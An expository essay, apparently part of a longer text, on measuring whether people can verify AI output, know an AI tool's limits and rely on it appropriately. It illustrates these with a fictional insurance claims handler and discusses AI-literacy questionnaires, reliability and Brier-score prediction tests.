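# Measuring whether people understand the AI systems they use

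## The three abilities and the terms used to describe them

Many people now do part of their work with an AI system that summarises documents, drafts text or recommends a decision, and any such system is sometimes wrong. Measuring whether people understand the AI they use means finding out whether they can tell when an output needs checking, know where the system tends to fail, and go along with it in the right cases. The rules for building these tests come from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Much of what is known about how people work with imperfect machines comes from research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators. More recently, education researchers have added the idea of "AI literacy".

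Many people know in a general way that AI makes mistakes, but that is little evidence that they can find them. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI (software that produces new text, images or video) makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported checking results at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a finding by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that 66% of employees trusted the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, without checking it. The two teams asked different people different questions, so their figures need not conflict. But neither figure shows whether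 the people who check are checking the right things, or whether they would find an error if there were one. Finding that out requires watching them work or giving them a test.

### A claims handler and her assistant

A claims handler at an insurance company decides claims for income lost through illness or injury. Each file contains typed hospital letters, laboratory results and a family doctor's handwritten notes. An AI assistant writes a one-page summary of the file and recommends paying or refusing the claim. The handler can open any of the original documents but doesn't have time to read them all, and the decision goes out under her name.

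She is fictional, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary. Vendors sell AI medical summaries to people in her job. *The AI Medical Summary Explained* (Mingopoulos, 2026), a sponsored piece in a trade journal, opens with an adjuster receiving 300 pages of records. *Claims AI's safest first win* (Green, 2026) describes a division of labour much like the one in the example, in which AI assembles the facts faster but the decision still needs human judgment. A handler who ignores her assistant can still miss things, though. At the insurer in *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (2025), handlers had identified 68 "claim parts" (items that specialists may go on to investigate) in 3,743 claims. The company's experts thought that share was too low, which was a main reason for bringing in AI to scan the claims.

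She can go wrong in several ways. Suppose the summary dates the start of a claimant's shoulder pain to March 2023, before the policy began, but the date in the surgeon's letter is March 2024. The whole claim depends on that date, and the letter would take a minute to find, but she refuses the claim without opening the letter.

Another file consists mostly of handwritten notes. The assistant misreads handwriting far more often than print, and the misread passages come out in the same smooth prose as everything else. The handler does not know this, so she checks the handwritten file as quickly as she would a typed one.

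Sometimes all the facts in the summary are correct and only the recommendation may be wrong. For example, the assistant might recommend refusing the claim under an exclusion clause that does not apply to this policy, and she accepts the recommendation. Or it might correctly recommend payment, and she overrides it because the claimant's story seemed odd to her.

### Three abilities

The missed date was a failure of *verification*, which means deciding whether an AI output needs checking, checking it, and finding what is wrong. With the handwritten notes, she lacked *limitation-awareness*, which means knowing which tasks a particular AI system is likely to fail at, and how. The wrong refusal and the wrong override were bad *reliance decisions*, which are choices about whether to act on the system's output or set it aside.

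A person can have one of these abilities and lack another, so one test cannot measure all three. One handler opens every document in every file and catches the wrong date, but doesn't know which files the assistant is likely to get wrong. When her caseload doubles, she has no basis for choosing what to skip. Her colleague can list the assistant's weak spots, starting with handwriting, but still signs off a handwritten file late on a Friday from the summary alone. A third handler checks well but draws the wrong conclusion, rejecting a sound recommendation because the summary misspelled the name of a clinic. A fourth cannot check at all because the doctor has not yet sent the original notes, but she may still rely on the assistant appropriately by holding the file back.

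*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a review of research on hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. It separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and from reliance, because a user can doubt an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without having found a particular mistake. It also distinguishes attempting verification from succeeding at it. For example, a handler who opens the surgeon's letter but misses the date has attempted verification without succeeding.

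In their terms, a reader may doubt an output because it looks implausible or contradicts something the reader already knows. A reader may also doubt it because they know that this category of content is error-prone, however this particular example looks. Only the second kind of doubt draws on limitation-awareness, and it is the only kind available for the handwritten notes, because a misread note in fluent prose looks fine. About 11% of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking said that they check when a result looks suspicious. The researchers warn that this habit fails when the errors are hard to spot.

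It is not certain how much limitation-awareness improves checking. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in three domains where people became better at catching an AI system's errors after receiving descriptions of where it tends to fail. They also found that no study in their review had varied the category of content within a single design, so nobody had shown directly that people check material more carefully when they know it is the risky kind. In most of the studies, researchers recorded only whether people ultimately relied on the answer, and inferred from that whether they had doubted and checked it.

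Some people also check by temperament. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer displayed beside each one. Three answers were right and three wrong, in a random arrangement, and a browser extension logged every page the participants visited. Whether someone checked depended mainly on their existing opinion of chatbots, and much less on the answer they were shown. Some always checked and others never did. These were trivia questions at ten pence each, so the result may not carry over to an office where a mistake costs somebody their income. Counting checks is still a poor way to score verification, because a person who looks up everything gets full marks without showing that they can tell when a check is needed.

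### What "understanding" means here

For these abilities, understanding an AI system means having a practical grasp of how it behaves in one's own work, which is different from knowing how such systems are built.

Suppose the insurer lends the claims department one of the engineers who developed the assistant. He can explain how a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers are set by training on examples, turns a scanned page into a summary, but he accepts every summary and recommendation the assistant gives him. The clerk at the next desk could not define a neural network, but compares the dates in the summary with the dates in the letters, opens anything handwritten, and catches the errors. Although the engineer would easily outscore the clerk on an exam about AI, the clerk is the one who understands the tool in this job.

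*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of 24 empirical publications on measuring competent use of AI, likewise observes that a person may know a great deal about AI and rely on it poorly, while another with little technical knowledge checks its output consistently. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, distinguishes information about a system's *performance* (what it does and how reliably) from information about its *process* (how it operates) and *purpose* (why its designers made it). In these terms, the clerk has performance information, while the engineer has plenty of process information but hasn't used it.

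Technical knowledge can still improve limitation-awareness, though the two are different. Lee and See note that people can estimate performance from an understanding of the underlying process. If the insurer installs a new version of the assistant next month, the clerk's sense of where it makes mistakes may be out of date, but someone who knows how it handles scanned pages could guess where the new version will make them. Catching errors demonstrates verification, but a tester would have to ask separately whether the clerk could tell a new colleague which files to watch, and why.

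### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, though people often conflate the two in everyday speech and in much research. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance means acting on the system's output. They connect the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as circumstances permit. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on can keep people from acting on their intentions.

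The handler can therefore trust her assistant and still read the originals because company rules require it. She can also distrust it and sign anyway because forty files are waiting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the second case, in which someone may have little trust in a system but still have to rely on it.

Measurements support this distinction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so trust scores account for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. More surprisingly, in a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See recount, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected *more* of its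 failures than people who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%) when the machine's reliability stayed constant. One such result proves little, but it is a reason not to infer a person's vigilance from an attitude score.

How finely the handler divides her trust also matters. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it reflects the capabilities of particular parts or modes of a system. The handler's trust is functionally specific if she trusts the assistant with typed letters and distrusts it with handwriting, but not if she gives it seven out of ten for everything, even if seven is a fair average.

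*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong output, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct output. Both are older than AI. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid in place of finding and weighing information oneself, can lead to over-reliance.

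*Appropriate reliance* means relying on AI output when one should and not otherwise, but researchers disagree about when one should. Suppose the handler accepts a correct recommendation without reading the file. The claimant gets the right decision, so a scoring rule based only on outcomes would count the handler as correct. Raees and Papangelis would call this mere compliance, because she has not distinguished good advice from bad. They found 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance objectively and grouped them under three competing views of what it is.

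### From an ability to a score

No one can observe limitation-awareness directly, so testers have to infer it from what a person says or does. They call an attribute like this, which a test is supposed to measure, a *construct*. A *competence indicator* is an observable answer or action that counts as evidence of an ability. For example, opening the surgeon's letter before refusing the claim would be a competence indicator for verification. This indicator is fallible, since the handler may open every letter out of habit, or open this one and miss the date.

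Whether an indicator justifies a conclusion about an ability is a question of *validity*. The 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test is therefore valid only for particular interpretations and uses. If a handler does well on a quiz about her assistant's weak spots, her score is decent evidence that she knows them and perhaps needs no further training on them. It is poor evidence that she will open the handwritten notes on a busy afternoon, and an employer who used the score to set her pay would need quite different support for that use.

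The evidence comes in four main forms. Most AI-literacy questionnaires are self-reports, in which people rate their own knowledge, skill or habits. A knowledge question, such as which of four documents the assistant is most likely to misread, has a right answer. In an observed task, a person works through a realistic file while the tester records what they check, find and decide. Records of daily work, such as logs of which documents a handler opened and which recommendations she overrode, show how people behave outside an announced test, but often no one knows afterwards which recommendations were correct.

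### AI literacy

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) is the best-known attempt to set out what ordinary users should know about AI, and it predates the chatbots most of them now use. It defines AI literacy as the competencies a person needs to judge AI technologies critically, communicate and work with AI effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko drew on 150 documents, from university syllabi to opinion polls, and identified 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it.

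Long and Magerko's fifth competency comes closest to the abilities of the claims handler. People with this competency can identify which types of problem AI handles well and which it handles less well, and use this to decide when to use AI and when to use human skills. This combines limitation-awareness with part of the reliance decision, but it concerns AI in general, whereas the handler needs to know about one assistant and one kind of document. General lists also become outdated. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge, and a reader who still relied on that would be badly informed.

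None of the 17 competencies is about checking a single output. The nearest, on interpreting data critically, concerns the data that a system learns from. This is a minor gap in a framework written for learners without a technical background, before most people had a tool that could write a summary on request. Long and Magerko also argued that most people who deal with AI in daily life will not need to know how to program it, which fits the clerk fairly well. Several of their other competencies, such as describing how computers represent knowledge or naming the steps of machine learning, would suit the engineer better.

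Researchers still build on the framework. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses it to predict how students will rely on language models, on the expectation that more literate students will verify more and depend less. Verí considers the 2020 domains useful but incomplete, because users of assistants that can carry out actions face choices that the early frameworks had no need to test: how much access to grant, whether to let the work continue after the plan changes, and whether an assistant's report that it ran the required checks is proof that it did.

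## Self-ratings, knowledge tests and observed performance

Researchers have turned frameworks like Long and Magerko's into questionnaires and tests. A systematic review by Tomáš Lintner, which Verí takes as a baseline, found 16 AI-literacy scales by mid-2024, of which thirteen were self-reports and three were performance tests. Nobody had examined measurement error for any of them or checked whether they worked the same way in different cultures. Several more tests have appeared since, so an insurer, for example, can now either ask its claims handlers how good they are with AI or test what they know. In the studies that did both, people's self-ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores.

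### What the instruments contain

On a self-rating scale, people say how far they agree with statements about themselves. In *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, schoolteachers rated a typical statement, "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), which Astrid Carolus and colleagues published in 2023, combines self-rated AI literacy with self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can manage a task. It has a ten-item short form. If the claims handler scores high on MAILS, she thinks she is good with AI, which may be true.

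*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a knowledge test of 20 four-option multiple-choice questions about generative AI. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on children's screen time and attention, and the test-taker chooses what to do next. The options are to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, get a second AI summary and compare the two, or compare the summary with the original paper. The last option is correct, and 72% of the 200 students in the pilot chose it. The handler is in nearly the same situation with the surgeon's letter.

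Other GLAT questions are further from her work. One is about the meaning of "token" (a unit of text that a language model processes), and another is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Zhang and colleagues object that such questions may pick up unfamiliarity with jargon, which would put the clerk at a disadvantage to the engineer. But some of the questions in their own test have the same problem. One is about which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied.

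The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), by André Markus and colleagues, has 51 questions in six areas, including detecting AI, ethics and generative AI. The team validated it with 514 German-speaking adults, then cut it to 12 questions (AICOS-S) and gave it to 2,131 people to establish norms. The median person got 8 right, and the team set 4 and 11 as the cut points for low and high scores. These norms would show how the handler compares with other German-speaking adults, but not whether 8 out of 12 is enough for someone who decides claims.

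Inbal Klein-Avraham and colleagues' 26-question scale, published in 2026, separates knowledge of facts and procedures from *epistemic* knowledge of how to interpret AI-generated information and how far to believe it. They validated it with 800 internet users in Israel, and those with more epistemic knowledge tended to trust generative AI less. The scale comes closer than the other knowledge tests to measuring whether people verify what AI tells them, but a person can score well on it without checking anything.

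*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) went back to self-report, but compared people's answers with their performance on a task. Of the 13 statements in the scale, five are about verification (such as "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear"), four are about wanting to understand how AI works, and four are about its effects on society.

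### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a score. If the handler took a second version of the same test next week, with different but equivalent questions, a reliable test would give her about the same result. Most of these teams report Cronbach's alpha, which they can calculate from a single sitting. For a test with k questions:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score)

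Alpha is near 0 when people's answers to different questions are unrelated. It approaches 1 when people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others, which makes total scores vary much more than they would if the answers were unrelated. Researchers usually accept .7 or more. GLAT reached .80 with 355 students, AICOS .83, and AICOS-S .71. Lau and colleagues' questionnaire reached .88 in one sample and .92 in another.

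Alpha is easier to interpret as a margin of error on one person's score. The usual formula multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of (1 − α). Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, gave GLAT to 6,746 new students. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4.04 and an alpha of .77, so the margin is about 1.9 questions. A student who got 12 out of 20 could easily have got 10 or 14 on an equivalent test. That is precise enough to compare two universities, but not for an employer to distinguish a handler who scored 12 from one who scored 13. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below average, so it is better for identifying people who need teaching than for identifying experts.

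Lau and colleagues gave their questionnaire twice to test whether scores last, which alpha does not show. Scores correlated .70 after one week and, in another group, .65 after two weeks. These correlations are moderate for a trait the researchers regard as fairly stable.

A score can also be very consistent without measuring what it is meant to measure. In the study of teachers, the self-ratings were slightly more consistent than the knowledge test (alpha of .89 versus .85). But someone who thinks well of herself will agree with most flattering statements, so self-ratings can be consistent because they measure people's opinion of themselves rather than their knowledge.

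### Do self-ratings match tested knowledge?

The evidence so far suggests that people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely correlate with their scores on objective tests. In September 2026, Verí pooled three studies in which the same people had done both. The correlations were .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 and .05 among 2,131. The combined correlation, which gives larger studies more weight, was .055, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156. Even at the top of that interval, self-ratings would account for only about 2.4% of the variation in tested knowledge.

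The estimate has serious weaknesses. All three studies come from one research programme and used a version of MAILS for the self-ratings. The largest study, of AICOS-S, carries 77% of the weight, and its published figures are inconsistent. The reported p-value is .11, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should have a p-value of about .02. The published p-value would fit a sample roughly half that size. Verí kept the figures as published, then tried leaving the study out. The estimate rose to .107, but its interval ran from −.747 to .828, too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

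The tests are probably not at fault, because AICOS correlated .58 with another objective measure of AI knowledge, and AICOS-S correlated .59. Random error in the scores does not explain the gap either. The standard correction for such error divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Verí did not apply it, but if both instruments had a reliability of only .7, it would raise the correlation from .055 to about .08.

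A better objection is that MAILS and AICOS cover different things, so there was little reason to expect their scores to agree. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by basing a questionnaire and a test on the same framework and giving both to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The twelve correlations between the four parts of the questionnaire and the three parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. The highest was between self-rated and tested understanding of concepts. The study's closest measure of awareness of AI's limitations was the test of participants' ability to judge what AI can do, which correlated only .10 with their ratings of how well they evaluate AI.

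Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into six profiles. In one, 43 teachers rated themselves high but scored low on the test. In another, 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. The other 186 fell into profiles where the two measures were closer. Self-ratings can therefore be too high or too low, and an insurer that used them to choose whom to train would miss some overconfident people and train some competent ones unnecessarily.

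These labels are relative, however. A rating from 1 to 5 and a number of correct answers have no common unit, so the researchers standardised both. An "overestimator" therefore ranks higher among colleagues on self-rating than on knowledge. When the two measures are almost unrelated, there will always be some overestimators and some underestimators.

The paper is inconsistent about whether training helps people judge themselves more accurately. In the results, only teachers who had already studied AI literacy are reported to have overestimated themselves, but in the discussion, overestimation is described as milder among those teachers than among untrained ones.

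### Judging one's own work when AI has helped

Most self-rating scales cover general ability, but people can also overestimate how well they did on a specific task they have just finished. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises that experiment together with a second one on 452 people. With AI, participants gained about three points and overestimated their scores by about four.

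Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* explains that when people work without AI, those who do worst on a task usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when people used AI in experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, because participants overestimated themselves whatever their level of skill. Those with higher AI literacy were, if anything, more overconfident, so teaching people about AI may not by itself make them better judges of the work they do with it.

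A more recent study, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), found instead that people underestimated their performance. It asked 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI, to predict how many questions they would get right on a six-question final test. The average guess was too low in all five groups, by 0.93 of a question for people who had worked without AI and by 0.53 for people who had used an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

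The researchers also measured whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so .5 would mean that confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average was .75 without AI and .70 with the ordinary assistant, again with no significant difference between groups. This kind of accuracy matters more for the claims handler than her overall estimate, because if she feels less sure about the files she got wrong, she knows which ones to reopen.

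The two sets of results do not strictly conflict, since Fernandes and colleagues asked people about problems they had already solved with AI, while participants in the newer study predicted how they would do on a final test. But the results do show that an employer cannot correct self-ratings by lowering them all by a fixed amount, because the error does not always go in the same direction.

### What a knowledge score predicts

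Jin and colleagues tested whether GLAT scores were related to performance. They recruited 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds, who first took GLAT, rated their own skill with ChatGPT, and took a short test of reading charts. The students then saw charts of how two nurses had divided their time in a simulated ward. They wrote a short analysis and answered six questions, first alone and then with new data and a chatbot's help.

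Students with higher GLAT scores did better with the chatbot. With the other measures held constant, scoring one standard deviation higher on GLAT was associated with scoring 0.22 standard deviations higher on the assisted task (p = .04). Skill at reading charts was a stronger predictor, at 0.32, while self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not significantly predict performance (−0.16). The GLAT result is modest and comes from a small sample. It also concerns only how well students answered with a chatbot's help, because Jin and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the chatbot's replies and count who noticed them.

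Finney and colleagues have since given GLAT to a much larger group, students about to start at two American universities in 2025. The 3,037 students at James Madison University got 54% right on average, and the 3,709 at Auburn University got 63%. Students who planned to study science or engineering scored less than half a question higher than the rest, so intended major barely predicted knowledge. Finney and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of German, British and American students in which the Americans scored lowest on a knowledge test but reported more confidence in their abilities with AI.

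The 54% and 63% are rough figures. The students took the test remotely, with nobody watching, and knew the result would not affect their grades. Some will not have tried, and others could have asked a chatbot.

Low effort may also explain why the 61 students who said they *always* rely on AI for academic work averaged 6.9 out of 20, while every other group averaged between 10.9 and 12. With four options per question, guessing would give an average of 5, and the 26 such students at James Madison averaged 6.04. Some of them may have clicked through the whole survey without reading it. Finney and colleagues instead conclude that students with lower AI literacy were more likely to overuse AI. Across all the students, reported AI use and GLAT scores were almost uncorrelated (−.04).

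### From knowing about errors to catching one

Employers who use a knowledge test for this purpose are relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. The handler knows that language models make things up.
2. This summary contains something the model made up.
3. Therefore she will catch it.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless people who know that models make things up also check the particular statement that is wrong, and recognise the error when they see the evidence. That assumption about behaviour could easily be false. The handler in the first example would surely have agreed that AI summaries contain mistakes, but the date looked ordinary, so nothing prompted her to doubt it.

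The GLAT question about the research paper does not supply the premise, although it is about checking. The test-taker can see from the question that there is a decision to make, and comparing the summary with the original is one of four printed options. Choosing that option takes no extra time. At work nobody prompts the handler, and opening the letter takes a minute that she could spend on the next file. Testing for the general belief would also add little, because so many people already hold it, as Kelley and colleagues found.

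To test the premise, a study would have to measure people's knowledge of AI and then count how many planted errors each person catches. Jin and colleagues measured this knowledge but planted no errors, while Lau and colleagues showed people false statements but didn't test their knowledge of AI.

### A questionnaire compared with a task

In that fact-checking task, Lau and colleagues showed 191 adults twelve statements in a chatbot window, six true and six false. Each statement came with a link to a relevant page, a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link, and the researchers shuffled these arrangements for each participant. People marked each statement correct, incorrect or unsure.

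People who described themselves as more critical users judged the statements more accurately. Those who scored one point higher on the five-point questionnaire got about 7 percentage points more right, a little less than one extra statement out of twelve. The link between self-ratings and performance is real but small, with the questionnaire explaining 6% of the variation in accuracy. People trying to look good are unlikely to account for it, because in another of the team's samples the questionnaire scores had no correlation with a standard measure of that tendency (.01).

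The relationship between questionnaire scores and accuracy is harder to interpret because an answer of "unsure" always counted as wrong. Someone who guessed on every statement would get about half of them right, while someone who answered "unsure" every time would get none. The questionnaire predicted accuracy best for the statements that had no usable link, and on those statements high scorers were also less likely to answer "unsure". Lau and colleagues infer that these people looked for evidence elsewhere. Some may have, but they may also have known more about the topics, which the researchers did not measure, or been more willing to commit to an answer. In the claims office, that willingness would be a fault whenever the original documents had not arrived.

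When a statement had a relevant link, the total score no longer predicted accuracy reliably, although the five verification statements still predicted it weakly. The researchers observed people's judgements but relied on asking them afterwards how much they had checked, so the study cannot show directly that people who say they check are the ones who do.

### What self-report is good for

Self-reports are the best way to measure some things, such as how confident an insurer's handlers feel, whether they trust the assistant, or whether a training course made them feel more capable. Verí would also use them to find out what training people think they need. Self-ratings become a problem when someone treats them as proof of skill, for example by letting handlers skip a course because they rated themselves highly.

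Self-ratings are also more useful alongside a test score. Of two handlers who both get 8 out of 12 on AICOS-S, one may think she knows everything about the assistant while the other doubts every answer she gives. A trainer would want to treat them differently, but could not tell them apart by the test alone. To see how they handle a file, the insurer would have to watch them work through one.

People can also report reasons for their behavior that scores don't capture. A log might show that the handler never opened the surgeon's letter, but not whether she trusted the summary, didn't know the letter was there, or had too many other files to finish that day. She can say which it was, though her memory and her wish to look careful will affect her answer.

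## Knowing what a tool can and cannot do

The handler who checked a handwritten file as quickly as a typed one lacked limitation-awareness. To test for it, a researcher could ask her for general facts about AI, such as that language models make things up, or for facts about her own assistant, such as that it misreads handwriting. The researcher could also give her ten new files and ask which ones the assistant will get wrong. Only her answers about the files would show whether she can use what she knows.

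General knowledge tests mostly cover general facts, such as that an AI tool can invent information. That is true of every summary the tool writes, so knowing it doesn't help a user decide which file to open first. Verí describes work by Bogart and colleagues in US Navy robotics training, where a task that simulated the job revealed more about people's applied AI literacy than generic tests did.

Naming the assistant's own weak spots is more useful, and the insurer could help by handing out a list of them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls the entries on such a list behaviour descriptions, which describe how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. But a handler can memorise the list without being able to apply it. If a surgeon has crossed out the date on a typed letter and written in another by hand, the handler may think of the letter as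 typed and not open it, although the only words that matter are handwritten. She also can't tell from the entry "handwriting" whether the assistant misreads one handwritten note in three or one in fifty, and she would want to treat those two assistants very differently.

People can learn more about how a tool works without getting better at overseeing it, as an experiment with a writing assistant shows. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 48 people to watch one of two videos before writing a cover letter. One video explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it produces its suggestions. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. People who saw the fuller video correctly answered more questions about how the assistant works, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative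 to the length of their letters. Their finished letters also had more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that explanations make people careless. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. The researchers also introduced the mistakes themselves, so the fuller video's explanation of how the assistant works gave viewers little help in predicting which suggestions would be faulty.

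### The objection from habit

Some workers avoid a tool's failures without being able to predict them. A claims handler who learned the job before the assistant arrived may open the surgeon's letter first in every file because her first manager did. A wrong date in the assistant's summary would never mislead her, yet she might do no better than chance at predicting which summaries contain one. An insurer that took her off claims because of a poor prediction score would lose a reliable handler.

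This is a good reason not to use predictions as the only test. But her habit protects her only while the assistant's failures occur where she happens to look. If a new version starts to confuse laboratory results, she will keep opening surgeons' letters and miss the errors.

People who can predict a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers rigged the players' AI helpers to fail in specific situations. One helper failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood their helper's flaw were better at choosing when to use the helper, and they could prevent the failure by luring enemies out of that corner. The handler could do something similar by asking the clinic for a typed letter.

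### How prediction items work

A *prediction item* is a task for which the test-taker estimates the chance that the tool will succeed. For the claims assistant, the test would go like this:

1. The tester picks a set of real files, including some of the kinds the assistant finds difficult, and decides what counts as success. A sensible rule might be that the summary contains no error that would change the decision.
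2. The handler looks through each file and gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the assistant's summary will succeed. She does not see the summary, because then she could search it for mistakes, which is a test of verification.
3. The tester runs the assistant on every file, and an experienced handler grades the summaries.
4. The tester compares her probabilities with the results.

The usual way to make the comparison is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. If p is the probability she gave for a file, y is 1 when the assistant succeeds and 0 when it fails, and there are N files:

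Brier score = (1 / N) × sum of (p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a perfectly wrong one scores 1. Someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose the assistant succeeds on seven files out of ten:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 0.9 for all ten files | (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 | 0.25 |
| Worker B | 0.9 for seven files, of which six succeed; 0.3 for three files, of which one succeeds | (6 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.49 + 2 × 0.09) / 10 | 0.154 |
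| Average only | 0.7 for all ten files | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 | 0.21 |

Worker A, who believes the assistant is very good, gets the same score as someone who answers fifty-fifty for every file. The last row is the baseline, because a person can answer 0.7 for every file knowing only how often the assistant succeeds. That earns a score of 0.21, so only a lower score, such as Worker B's, is evidence that a person knows which files are risky.

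The score also rewards honesty. If the handler believes the chance of success is q but writes down p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, but she can make the second zero by writing down what she believes.

Raw scores from different sets of files are not comparable, though. If the assistant succeeded on 95% of files, a worker who always said 0.95 would score about 0.05 while knowing nothing about individual files. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a study of how well AI models forecast real events, deals with this by also reporting a *Brier skill score*, which measures improvement over always predicting the average. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the score from always predicting the average. Worker B's is 0.27 and Worker A's is −0.19.

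Ten files are enough to explain the method but too few to grade a person. If one more of Worker B's seven "safe" files had gone wrong, her score would have risen from 0.154 to 0.234. A real test would need many more files and several runs of the assistant on each, since a language model can summarise the same file correctly one time and wrongly the next. *Blind Spots* (2026) did this with AI models that forecast their own success. It asked for a probability before each task, let the model attempt the task repeatedly, and compared the forecast with every attempt. The same design would work for people, though nobody should expect to reach a score of zero. If the assistant gets a certain file right eight times in ten, even the ideal forecast of 0.8 will score 0.16 on it.

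### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score measures two abilities together. *Calibration* is how closely a person's probabilities match the tool's success rate. If she is well calibrated, the tool succeeds on about nine in ten of the files she rates at 0.9. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to the successes than to the failures. When the tool succeeds on 70% of the files, a person who says 0.7 for every file is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination.

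A person can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. Suppose Worker C says 0.6 for the seven files that succeed and 0.5 for the three that fail. She rates every success above every failure, but her Brier score is 0.187, worse than Worker B's, because her estimates for the successful files were much too low.

A formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to AI models' ratings of their own answers, pulls the two apart:

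Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability a person uses and the tool's success rate on the files given that probability. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the tool and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here. Worker A gets 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, Worker B gets roughly 0.002 − 0.058 + 0.21, and Worker C gets 0.187 − 0.21 + 0.21.

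The difference matters when the workers act on their forecasts. Suppose each of them opens the original documents whenever her forecast is below 0.8. Worker A opens nothing and misses all three failures. Worker B opens three files and finds two of the failures. Worker C opens all ten, although she could tell which three were bad. If each had time to open only three files, Worker C would do best. A worker needs discrimination to choose which files to open first and calibration to know when she can stop. A tester should report both. Asking people to pick the riskiest files measures discrimination alone, and it also suits people who dislike giving numerical forecasts.

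AI models can show the same split when they forecast their own performance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of resolving each. Its estimates for 87 of them averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was .351, worse than the .25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Yet a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. If the claims assistant behaved like this, its confidence ratings could help the handler decide what to open first but would badly mislead her about how much to open.

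### What people learn about a tool's errors

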